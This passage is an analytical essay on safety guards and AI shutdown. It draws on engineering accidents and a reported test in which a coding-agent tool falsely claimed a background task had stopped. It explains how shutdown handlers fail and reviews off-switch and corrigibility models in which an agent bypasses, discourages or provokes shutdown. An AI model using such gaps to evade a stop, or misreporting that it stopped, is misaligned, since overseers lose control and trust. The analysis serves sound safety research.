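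The last three rows assume that the versions fail independently, and the last two also assume a check that never makes a mistake. Foo says that Sha recognised these assumptions as hard to meet in practice. The formula is a convenient choice that fits the postulates, not a law derived from failure data, so the percentages are useful only for comparing designs. Sha also counts a formally verified component that developers can reuse unchanged as having no remaining logical complexity (L = 0). The formula then gives the component no chance of failing, which is more than a proof can establish.

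### The Simplex design

Simplex is Sha's design for using a simple backup to control a physical system. The University of Illinois slides illustrate the basic idea with power steering in a car. The powered system makes steering easy, but if the power fails, a mechanical connection still lets the driver steer. The backup has to meet only the safety requirement, so it can be much simpler than the main system.

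In Simplex, a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple, well-understood controller stands by. A decision module repeats these steps many times a second:

1. It measures the system's state, such as its position and speed.
2. It works out what state the complex controller's next command would lead to.
3. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, it allows the command, even if nobody can tell whether the command is a good one.
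4. Otherwise, it rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

The recovery region is the set of states from which the simple controller can recover. It is smaller than the set of states that are safe at the moment. A car moving at 20 metres a second, one metre from a wall, has not crashed, but it's too late to brake. If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres a second every second, it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the module checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, or slightly more if it is accelerating. So the module has to switch to the brakes at least 42 metres from the wall.

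For systems with more variables, Sha uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity rather like energy that keeps falling while the simple controller runs. The states in which it is below a chosen level form an ellipsoid. Under the simple controller, a system that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside it and settles at the desired state. Engineers find the largest ellipsoid that fits within the system's physical and safety limits, and switch to the simple controller when the system reaches its edge. The method works for systems that engineers can describe with linear equations, or with different linear equations for different operating ranges.

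Sha's group demonstrated the design with an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end, which people could control over the internet. Foo reports that users could upload their own control software, including software with deliberate bugs. When control began to deteriorate, the system took over and kept the rod from falling.

Simplex avoids part of the problem with a searching agent because its guarantee doesn't depend on how often or why the complex controller misbehaves. The decision module checks every command, so if the recovery region is right, even a hostile controller can't push the system out of it. The agent could still look for a mistake in the region, the sensors, the decision module or the backup, and PB has to cover all of these. Sha says engineers have to verify that the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works correctly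 despite every fault the designers have allowed for.

To calculate the recovery region, engineers also have to know how the physical system responds to each command, how accurate the sensors are, how strong the brakes or motors are, and how large a disturbance could be. On an icy road where the car can slow by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 100 metres to stop. If the decision module still switches at 42 metres, the car will hit the wall even though the module follows its rule exactly. Foo notes that engineers typically have no precise model of a chemical process, so they may have to find the recovery region by experiment.

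*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, describes a later version in which both controllers can be unverified. Even the backup doesn't have to be simple if the model of the system is good enough. At each step, the backup proposes a series of commands that starts with the main controller's next command and ends in a state that is easy to keep safe. If the decision module can prove the whole series safe, it lets the main controller act and stores the rest of the series. If not, it follows the last series it stored. In simulations, this kept 15 F-16 aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart as they crossed the centre of a circle, even though the backup was based on neural networks. However, it requires a more complicated decision module, which has to check each series quickly and needs an accurate model of the aircraft.

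A design like this could work for an AI system that flies a drone. It would be much harder to apply to an agent that writes emails and edits company records, because nobody has equations that predict how people will respond to an email, and nobody has identified a set of states from which a simple program can always recover.

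## Accidents in which simple guards failed

To use the risk formulas, assessors need a probability that the guard is flawed, and they mostly have to imagine what the flaw might be. In a few accidents, investigators have worked out what the flaw was. The guards in the four accidents below each had a task that can be described in one sentence: close the pipeline when a tank is full, switch off a faulty navigation unit, cut a pipe and seal an oil well, or block a radiation beam when a turntable is in the wrong position.

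### Buncefield, 2005

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at Buncefield, an oil depot north of London. A gauge showed the level on a screen in the control room and was supposed to sound three alarms as the tank filled. A separate switch above the highest of these alarm levels was meant to close the valves on the incoming pipelines and sound a final alarm, whatever the gauge showed.

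According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the UK's safety and environmental regulators, the gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning. The screen showed a constant level, so none of the three alarms sounded. The petrol then rose past the separate switch, which did nothing, and by 5:37 it was spilling from vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

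The switch was very simple. When the tank's floating lid rose far enough, it lifted a hanging weight, which raised a magnet that operated an electrical contact. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had added a lever so that people could test the switch without filling the tank.

| Lever position | Purpose | Effect on a switch that guards against overfilling |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Testing | Sets off the alarm circuit |
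| Horizontal | Normal use | Switch responds to the lid |
| Down | Testing switches that detect a low level | Disables the switch |

A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. TAV didn't explain this to Motherwell Control Systems, the company that installed the switch. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. After each test, the lever was either down or free to fall.

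The tank's original switch, from the early 1980s, had no provision for testing, according to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. The lever made testing possible, but it also gave the switch a state in which it did nothing. Test records would not have shown this, because the switch worked when a technician raised the lever and could stop working when the technician let go.

Of the six conditions, the requirement that the guard is always consulted failed most directly, because the petrol could rise past the switch without affecting it. The underlying mistake was assuming that whoever installed and tested the switch would know what the padlock was for. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) treats "replace the padlock" as a safety constraint that TAV placed on the maintenance technicians. But TAV sold the switch to Motherwell, so the rule had to pass through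 at least one other company to reach them. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, so the switch no longer depends on anyone knowing the rule.

The tank nominally had two independent protections, a gauge and a switch, but people relied on each to make up for the other. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it and letting it settle again, and they did not always record the fault. The Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge made the depot depend more on the switch, while the switch was often out of action, which made the depot depend more on the gauge. In 2004 the depot had kept Tank 912 in use for almost three months after learning that its previous switch didn't work.

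The control screen also showed a red emergency stop button that was supposed to close the valves on the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that.

A more complicated guard might have done better. The JRC reports that the gauge's software could compare the level with the delivery an operator had entered and warn of a mismatch, such as a constant level in a tank that was filling. Apparently nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912. Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield* says the official investigation board called for automatic overfill protection, independent of the operators, and for a move from simple high-level switches to more advanced "fail-safe" sensors. A fault in a fail-safe sensor triggers a stop. The Buncefield switch gave no signal when the level was safe or when the switch was disabled, so the operators could learn very little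 from the lack of a signal.

### Ariane 5, 1996

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. It steered using a navigation unit that worked out which way the rocket was pointing and how fast it was moving from gyroscopes and accelerometers. A second unit with identical hardware and software ran as a backup.

The guard was a rule in each unit's software. If the unit's computer detected any exception (an error that interrupts normal processing), it had to report a failure, record the error and shut down. This makes sense for random hardware faults, because if a component breaks in one unit, the other is almost certainly still working, and a broken unit that keeps sending plausible numbers could be dangerous.

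The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened:

1. A routine for aligning the unit before launch kept running after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment, and it had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it.
2. The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large.
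3. The backup unit detected the exception and shut down. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same.
4. The main computer read the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket veered off course and broke up, about 39 seconds after the start of main engine ignition.

The Inquiry Board says the rule switched off "two still healthy critical units". The number that overflowed belonged to a routine that served no purpose in flight, and the units could have kept providing their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

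Both units followed the rule exactly. The specification was wrong because it assumed that an exception meant a hardware fault, which would be unlikely to affect both units at once. A design fault in identical software is a common cause of failure, so the second unit gave no protection against it. The shutdown also failed the safe-state condition. A rocket in flight needs orientation data, and the unit couldn't restart because the rocket's orientation was too hard to recalculate after a shutdown.

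The board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data, but a sensor with a real hardware fault could then send the main computer wrong data. The board also recommended confining an exception to the task that caused it. This seems safer, and in this accident it would have stopped only the unnecessary routine.

The engineers had considered the overflow. They identified seven variables that might cause one and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they believed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true on Ariane 4. The project partners had agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory in the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. Full-system simulations used software models in place of the real units.

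Like the Boeing 777's backup controller, the Ariane software had a good service record, but that record came from a rocket that accelerated differently. A service record is evidence about a guard only under the conditions in which the guard has already worked.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

In April 2010 the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. They had misread a pressure test and believed that cement had sealed the bottom of the well. The only remaining physical barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and seals on the seabed. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, which *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, 2012) compares to massive metal scissors. The ram's two blades were meant to cut through the drill pipe and close off the well.

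A "deadman" system was supposed to fire the ram automatically if it lost power and communications from the rig, communication between its two control pods, and hydraulic pressure. It had its own batteries and stored hydraulic fluid. The pods, known as blue and yellow, each contained two computers, and any one of the four should have been enough to fire the ram.

The US Chemical Safety Board found wiring faults in both pods (*Macondo Investigation Report Volume 2*, 2014). It believes that missing or disconnected wires made the blue pod behave as if it had lost contact with the rig. The pod then ran its main battery flat before the accident while it waited for the other signs of an emergency.

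Each of the yellow pod's two computers powered one coil in the valve that controlled the ram, and either coil alone could open the valve. But someone had wired the coils so that their magnetic fields opposed each other.

| Coils with power | Valve with correct wiring | Valve with the yellow pod's wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Opens | Stays shut |
| One | Opens | Opens |
| Neither | Stays shut | Stays shut |

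One computer's battery was weak and had probably failed in the cold water near the seabed. That left one coil working on its own, so the valve could open. The CSB says the two faults "fortuitously cancelled each other out". On this account, only one of the four redundant computers could fire the ram, and only because the other computer in its pod had no power. Replacing the weak battery would probably have disabled the system.

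At about 9:43 p.m. on 20 April, after oil and gas had reached the rig, the crew closed a rubber seal around the pipe, but it leaked. Around 9:47 they closed a pipe ram, a stronger seal, and the flow from the well stopped. But more oil and gas were already on their way up to the rig, and the first explosions began at about 9:49. Someone then pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the shear ram and released the rig, but it had no apparent effect. The accident killed eleven workers.

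The CSB thinks the explosions cut the connections to the rig and triggered the deadman system, which probably fired the shear ram. But the drill pipe was no longer in the middle. After the crew had closed the pipe ram, pressure built up inside the pipe while the pressure outside it, above the seal, stayed much lower. According to the CSB's modelling, this difference made the pipe buckle to one side. Part of it lay beyond the edge of the blades, so the shear ram squeezed that part instead of cutting it and couldn't close fully. The shear ram also punctured the pipe, which let the oil flow again.

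Investigators disagree about when the ram fired. It may not have fired until 22 April, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered it, though the CSB acknowledges that it can't rule out every alternative. Some earlier reports relied on tests of the valve that were misleading because the test equipment energised both coils when the testers thought they were energising one, and vice versa. When the ram fired, the pipe was off-centre, and it was not designed to cut pipe in that position.

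The most important condition that failed was therefore that the surroundings are as assumed. If the CSB is right about the timing, another guard had worked a few minutes earlier and changed those surroundings, and the ram then made the situation worse. The wiring faults meant that the guard was also incorrect, and the dead batteries deprived it of power. Even in normal conditions, the ram was a doubtful guard for most of the drilling, because it could not reliably cut the 6⅝-inch pipe that the rig had used every day except 20 April.

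Weekly tests covered the parts of the blowout preventer that the crew used in everyday drilling, but neither US regulations nor industry guidance required tests of the deadman system. The CSB says the miswired parts could not have passed the manufacturer's acceptance tests, so a check before installation should have found them. A later test of the complete system might have missed them. After the accident, investigators ran the deadman sequence on the yellow pod three times, and the ram closed each time, though only after a delay the first time. The CSB concludes that the weak battery died during the first test, which allowed the valve to open.

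### Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed eleven, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. There was never an official investigation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account, pieced together from lawsuits, correspondence and government records.

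The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. A turntable moved equipment into the beam to spread the electrons out or turn them into X-rays. A third position held only a mirror, which let the operator use ordinary light to see where the beam would land. Firing the beam in this position would give the patient a concentrated dose. Older machines used mechanical interlocks to prevent such mistakes, but AECL replaced many of them with software checks.

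Leveson and Turner explain how one of these checks failed. While the machine was preparing for treatment, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, adding 1 to a variable called Class3 on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable only if Class3 was not zero, and blocked treatment if the turntable was in the wrong position.

Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold values from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 returned it to 0, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. On 17 January 1987, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, an operator gave the "set" command when Class3 had just returned to 0 and the turntable was still in the mirror position. The patient's prescription was 86 rads, but he may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer, and died in April from complications of the overdose.

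If the operator's timing was effectively random, the chance of hitting the gap was 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. A tester who put the turntable in the wrong position and tried to start treatment ten times would have had a 96% chance of seeing the check work every time. After a hundred attempts, the tester would still have had a 68% chance of missing the fault. But someone who knew about the variable could have tested all 256 values quickly.

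The check failed the correctness condition, so the program sometimes skipped it. The repair set Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of incrementing it. The variable only had to indicate whether to perform the check, so two values would have been enough.

This is good evidence for keeping guards simple, in the sense of leaving out anything they don't need. Two of the other accidents also involved an unnecessary feature that added a way to fail. The lever at Buncefield had a lower position that was useless on a high-level switch, and the alignment routine on Ariane 5 had no purpose after lift-off. Removing features would have helped much less at Macondo, where the decisive problem was the position of the pipe.

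### The same fault in the Therac-20

A different software error caused two earlier overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If an operator corrected the treatment type from X-ray to electrons during that time, one part of the program used the new setting and another kept the old one. Both patients died. One may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180. That overdose overwhelmed the machine's dose sensors, so their readings were too low. The operator, who was used to harmless pauses, told the machine to continue.

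The older Therac-20 contained the same software fault. Leveson and Turner describe how Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, found it after hearing about the Therac-25. He had noticed that whenever a new class of students started using his machine, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then not for months. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, some of which triggered the fault. When that happened, the Therac-20's independent monitoring circuits kept the electron beam from turning on, so no patient received an overdose.

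Accidents rarely offer such a close comparison. The Therac-20 and the Therac-25 both had the fault, but only the Therac-25, which lacked independent hardware protection, injured anyone. The machines also differed in other ways, since the Therac-20 was based on an older machine that could work without a computer. The comparison also doesn't cover the fault at Yakima, which was in a different part of the software. But the evidence isn't limited to injury counts, because the mechanism is clear. On the Therac-20, a circuit that didn't depend on the software stopped it from doing something dangerous.

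AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, but it left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL blamed a small position switch, modified it, and claimed that this improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. An independent consultant recommended a separate position sensor on the turntable instead. When a patient at Yakima developed a strange striped burn that December, the hospital's staff didn't believe the machine could be responsible, partly because of the modification and AECL's claim about it.

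In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told AECL that the machine needed a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit, independent of the software, that cut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, whatever the cause. The earlier protection needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver a fatal dose. An AECL manager said the changes planned after the Tyler accidents, which had not yet reached Yakima, would have prevented the overdose there.

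Leveson and Turner quote an FDA official, Edward Miller, who wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem but was confident that the added hardware and software protections would prevent another catastrophe. The argument for simple guards is most persuasive here, because the FDA did not have to understand the whole program to see that a beam can do far less damage if it shuts off after one pulse.

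### Does safety belong to the system?

Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, concludes more generally from the Therac-25 that a program is safe or unsafe only as part of a particular system, so nobody can establish its safety by examining the program alone. Her best evidence is that the same fault was a nuisance in one Therac machine and lethal in another. Similarly, the Ariane alignment routine was harmless on one rocket and destroyed the next.

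She also separates safety from reliability. The Therac-25's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL took this reliability as evidence of safety. Fixing faults one at a time does not make complex software safe either, because it will always contain another fault. On this view, a guard can be correct or reliable by itself, but whether it makes anything safer depends on what surrounds it, so it makes little sense to call a guard safe because it is simple.

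Well-placed interlocks do prevent harm, as they did in the Therac-20. Leveson and Turner conclude that designers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe. Other investigators who had seen guards fail did not recommend doing without them either. The Competent Authority repeated an earlier finding, from a refinery explosion in Texas, that overfill protection should be independent of the equipment used for normal monitoring.

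So the disagreement is mainly about how much anyone can conclude from the guard alone. The Therac-20's circuits were well placed because they monitored the beam itself rather than the software's readings of it, they worked without the software, and turning off the beam left the patient safe. The Ariane rule fails the last of these conditions, because a rocket can't safely fly without navigation data. An engineer can check all three conditions before an accident, and they are a better guide to a guard's likely benefit than a line count would be.

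But the Buncefield switch passes all three. It responded to the tank's lid directly, it was separate from the gauge, and stopping the flow would have been safe. It failed because of what happened between the manufacturer, the installer and the depot, which a drawing of the tank would not have shown. Leveson's view seems right here. Even a well-placed guard needs people to install it properly, test it and notice when it stops working.

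A guard can also lose its independence without anyone deciding that it should. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson looks back after 30 years and observes that where designers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Such a hardware interlock may share a fault with the program it is supposed to guard against.

### Why accident reports cannot give failure rates

We can't infer from four failures that simple guards usually fail, because a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of demands. An accident report normally describes one failure and doesn't count the demands that the guard met.

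An invented example shows how much this matters. Two groups of fuel depots each have one overflow a year, but for very different reasons.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Times a year that a tank is about to overflow | 1,000 | 2 |
| Share of these in which the switch fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Overflows a year | 1 | 1 |
| Overflows prevented a year | 999 | 1 |

Investigators would write one report a year about each group, and every report would describe a failed switch. From the reports alone, no one could tell that the switches in group A are 500 times as reliable. Nor can anyone tell how reliable simple guards are from the four cases that Littlewood and Rushby use. Harm occurs only when the working system fails and the guard is flawed, so anyone who studies only harmful events will find a failed guard nearly every time, whether flawed guards are common or rare.

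Successful guards leave few records because little happens when they work. The Therac-20's circuits may have protected patients many times, but people saw only blown fuses. Borger recognised what was happening only because he knew about the Therac-25 accidents. Leveson and Turner don't say how often the fuses blew at other hospitals, and quite possibly nobody counted them.

Accident reports mention some guards that worked, but only when something else failed. On Ariane 5, the self-destruct system worked as designed once the rocket began to break up. At Macondo, after the well failed, the pipe ram stopped the flow for a few minutes. At Buncefield, after a tank failed, a containment wall with metal seals in its joints held up well in the fire, while others leaked badly.

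Failures can go unrecorded too, so counting known accidents could make a guard look better or worse than it is. Nobody carefully investigated the first known Therac-25 overdose, in Georgia in June 1985. The staff at Yakima attributed the first patient's striped burn to "cause unknown" and reconsidered only when the second patient was hurt a year later. Managers at the Buncefield depot didn't know how often the gauge had stuck.

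It would help if operators logged every time a guard acted, including apparent false alarms, and investigated what triggered it. They could also test guards regularly under realistic conditions. These tests have to cover the whole path from the hazard to the response and leave the guard in working order. The lever test at Buncefield bypassed the floating lid and could leave the switch disabled.

Of these four guards, only the Therac-25's turntable check has a failure rate that can be calculated. Its code implies a 1 in 256 chance of failure each time an operator gives the command with the turntable in the wrong position. Nobody recorded how often operators did that, so the rate of overdoses can't be calculated from this figure.

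A single accident can disprove a claim that something is impossible. After the first overdose at Tyler, AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine, found nothing, and reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to repeat what she had typed. He had to practise entering the correction fast enough, but eventually he could produce the fault at will.

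## Shutdown handlers

A shutdown handler succeeds only if everything the agent has started stops, or at least stops doing harm. The 20-line stop program described earlier ends only one process on one computer. By the time an operator presses the stop button, the agent may also have started a test script in the background, passed some of its work to a sub-agent on a rented server, scheduled a job for later that night and submitted a payment.

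### From the button to the halted computation

1. The press closes a circuit, and the program should see the signal at its next check, within a tenth of a second. If the operator only taps the button and lets go between two checks, the program never sees the press. Industrial emergency stop buttons avoid this by staying down until someone releases them.
2. The program uses the process number it read at start-up. If the agent crashed at noon and restarted, it now has a different number. The old number may belong to nothing, or to an unrelated program, because operating systems reuse them.
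3. The program issues the kill command. On Linux, a process can ignore a request to finish but not a forced kill. Even a forced kill may have to wait if the process is in the middle of certain disk operations.
4. The agent's process ends, but the test script keeps running, because killing a process on Linux doesn't kill the processes it started. The system assigns them a new parent, usually the first process that ran when the computer started, and they carry on.
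5. At midnight the scheduled job starts. It belongs to the computer's scheduler, which is still running.
6. The sub-agent continues, because a process number on one computer means nothing on another. Somebody has to contact the rented server, cancel the sub-agent's access or ask the hosting company to switch it off.
7. The bank processes the payment. Only the bank can cancel it.

The stop can fail at any of these steps even though the 20 lines contain no mistake. If the program reaches the kill command, it also writes a log line, but that line shows only that the program issued the command.

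Designers can easily fix part of this. On Linux, they can put the agent and everything it starts in a control group, which the system can kill as a whole and which an ordinary process does not have permission to leave. The handler can then check that the group is empty before it reports success. This deals with the test script, but not with the midnight job, the rented server or the payment.

*Human Control* (2023), a mathematical analysis of shutdown, makes a similar distinction. It uses one variable for the AI's decision to obey and another for whether the AI and any subagents have shut down.

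### Stopping tasks in three coding agents

In October 2026, *Ring-0 by Default* reported a test of how well three command-line coding agents could stop their own background tasks. The researchers ran each product in a fresh container and replaced the model with a script, so that the tool calls were the same every time. They judged the result by the container's list of running processes rather than the tools' own messages, because in another test a tool had printed "deleted" for a command that the product had refused to run.

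They did five runs per product and got the same result each time.

| Product | Response to a request to stop a task | The task's process |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Reported success and removed the task from its list | Kept running |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Sent Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session | Stopped |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Had no tool for stopping tasks | Not applicable |

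The underlying problem is the one in step 4. A coding agent usually runs a command through a wrapper, a shell process that starts the command and waits for it to finish. If the task number refers to the wrapper and not the command, the wrapper can end while the command keeps running. In Claude Code, the false report also made the fault harder to notice, because the surviving process no longer appeared in its task list.

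All five runs gave the same result, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still goes down to 57%, so the researchers report only that they saw no exceptions. The results also apply to particular versions, and the researchers have notified the vendors. More importantly, they tested a tool that the agent uses to manage its own tasks, not an operator's emergency stop. An operator could still have killed the surviving process or shut down the whole container, but would first have had to know that the reported success was false.

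Codex CLI's method worked precisely in this test, and it is a good way to stop an ordinary task. But it is poorly suited to stopping a task that resists shutdown, because a program can be written to ignore Ctrl-C.

The researchers recommend task numbers that cover a process and all its descendants, and a stop that checks whether it worked. They also found that a scheduled task in Claude Code survived when they resumed a session, although it didn't run during the 200 seconds they waited. An emergency stop would need to cancel such schedules too.

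### Systems that stop by default

The 20-line program can act only if the button, the cable, the computer and the operating system all work. A fail-safe design instead lets the guarded system run only while certain parts keep working. On a train with air brakes, for example, pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. The deadman system at Macondo worked the opposite way in one respect, because it needed battery power to close the well.

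A watchdog timer is a counter, separate from the main program, that forces a reset when it reaches zero. A program that is working normally keeps setting it back to its starting value. The timer can reset a frozen computer, which a stop program on the same computer can't do. But setting the timer back shows only that one piece of code is still running, and an agent doing something harmful may be working normally. An expired watchdog also usually restarts the computer, and a service manager may then start the agent again. *Ring-0 by Default* notes that the three coding agents had no watchdog even for the simpler problem of a loop that makes no progress.

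A dead-man switch stops a machine when its operator stops acting. A train driver, for example, has to keep a pedal pressed, so the train stops if the driver collapses or walks away. An AI agent could similarly be made to stop unless someone confirms every hour that it should continue. The weakness is that people may confirm out of habit without looking.

Permission that expires is probably the most useful of these designs for agents spread over several machines. Suppose the agent and its sub-agents need an access key to use company systems, each key lasts 60 seconds, and a small program they cannot influence issues new keys until someone presses the stop button. After the press, every copy loses access within a minute, including copies nobody knew about. But the company's systems have to check the key on every request, and the design does not stop a copy that can do harm without using those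 systems.

Stopping by default also causes false stops. If one renewal in 1,000 fails by chance, an agent that needs a renewal every minute, or 1,440 a day, has a 76% chance of at least one false stop each day (1 − 0.999^1440). Designers could let the agent continue until three renewals in a row have failed. If failures were independent, the daily chance of a false stop would drop to about one in 700,000, but a real stop could then take three minutes. Failures are not independent during a network outage, which would make all three renewals fail together.

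False stops matter most when stopping is dangerous. A train on fire is usually safer outside a tunnel than stopped inside it. The Ariane 5 navigation units shut down when the rocket still needed them. An agent stopped while moving 10,000 customer records may leave 6,000 in the new database and 4,000 in the old one. If someone then restarts it from the beginning, it may send the same emails or payments twice.

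One remedy is a grace period, in which the handler signals the agent to finish or undo its current step and kills it if it hasn't stopped after, say, ten seconds. This is sensible for an agent that is mistaken, but it gives a hostile agent ten seconds' warning, enough time to send thousands of requests. Where an immediate halt is unsafe, designers need something reliable that can take over, like the simple controller in Simplex.

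### The off-switch game

None of these mechanisms removes an agent's reasons for interfering with its shutdown. In the earlier risk formula, *q* is the probability that the agent looks for a way around its guard. This probability depends much more on what the agent wants and believes than on the handler's code.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that has the same goals as its human but is unsure what they are. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which gives U. It can switch itself off, which gives 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

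Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the human always chooses correctly and so prevents the bad outcome, waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone.

In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

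Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Here Δ = 7 − 1 = 6. If Δ is negative, the robot does better by not consulting the human.

The result changes if the human makes mistakes. The table assumes, for simplicity, that the human makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, whatever is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

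| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 5% of the time | Better choice with the imperfect human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 6.35 | Wait |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.395 | Act |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | Act |

At 99% confidence, the robot waits only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, even if the human never errs. Not waiting can be the right behaviour. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

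The formula has no term for how simple the switch is. But frequent false stops, discussed above, increase the error rate, so besides interrupting work, they could give a confident robot more reason to bypass the switch.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, more uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and that the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. The game also covers only a single decision, in which the human's choice is the robot's only source of further information. If the robot could learn the human's preferences in another way, it might disable the switch, learn them, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines cases where the human and the AI know different things, and finds that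 giving either one more information can make the AI defer less.

### Neither resisting nor seeking shutdown

The robot in the game cares only about what the human wants, whereas Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, started from an agent whose goal may be wrong. They asked whether designers could add a reward for shutting down that gave the agent no reason to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button.

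Suppose an agent scores 10 for completing its task, or *c* for shutting down after the operators press the button. There is a 50% chance that they press it. The agent can talk them out of pressing it, which lowers the chance to 10%, or provoke them into pressing it, which raises the chance to 90%. Either takes effort, which reduces the score for completing the task to 9.

| Agent's choice | Expected score | *c* = 5 | *c* = 9 | *c* = 12 |
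|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 + 0.5*c* | 7.5 | **9.5** | 11 |
| Discourage a press | 8.1 + 0.1*c* | **8.6** | 9 | 9.3 |
| Provoke a press | 0.9 + 0.9*c* | 5.4 | 9 | **11.7** |

The agent leaves the button alone only if the shutdown reward *c* is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering with the button didn't lower its score, *c* would have to be exactly 10. The right value also depends on the task. If the agent found a way to score 20 instead of 10, it would again have a reason to resist shutdown when *c* is 9. Setting *c* too high may be worse than setting it too low, because an agent that can't press the button itself might do deliberate harm to make people press it.

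A carefully matched reward makes the agent indifferent to shutdown, so the agent has no reason to spend effort on two other things Soares and colleagues want: repairing a broken shutdown button, or at least reporting it, and creating only subagents that obey shutdown commands. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

They also reject simply penalising manipulation, because the agent would then have a reason to look for kinds of manipulation that the penalty doesn't cover. They think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", which is also an argument against relying on external guards. This seems right as a design aim, but until developers can verify that an agent has no wish to resist, a guard is still useful in case it does.

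Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved more general results, which don't require the agent to maximise a score. He considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Under conditions that look harmless, such as preferences that don't depend on which other options are available, he shows three things:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
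- An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- A patient agent will pay a cost now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

The difficulty is that patience also helps make an agent useful for long tasks. MuZero, a game-playing AI from Google DeepMind, doesn't pose this problem because it doesn't know that people can shut it down, and it has no way to stop them.

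Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that these theorems describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, yet drop it when told to. Similarly, a request to stop is evidence that something is about to go wrong, and an agent that cares about people's preferences would take it into account. Thorstad accepts that developers may not manage to create an agent that always does what people want, but he thinks it is a much stronger claim that the agent would ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe.

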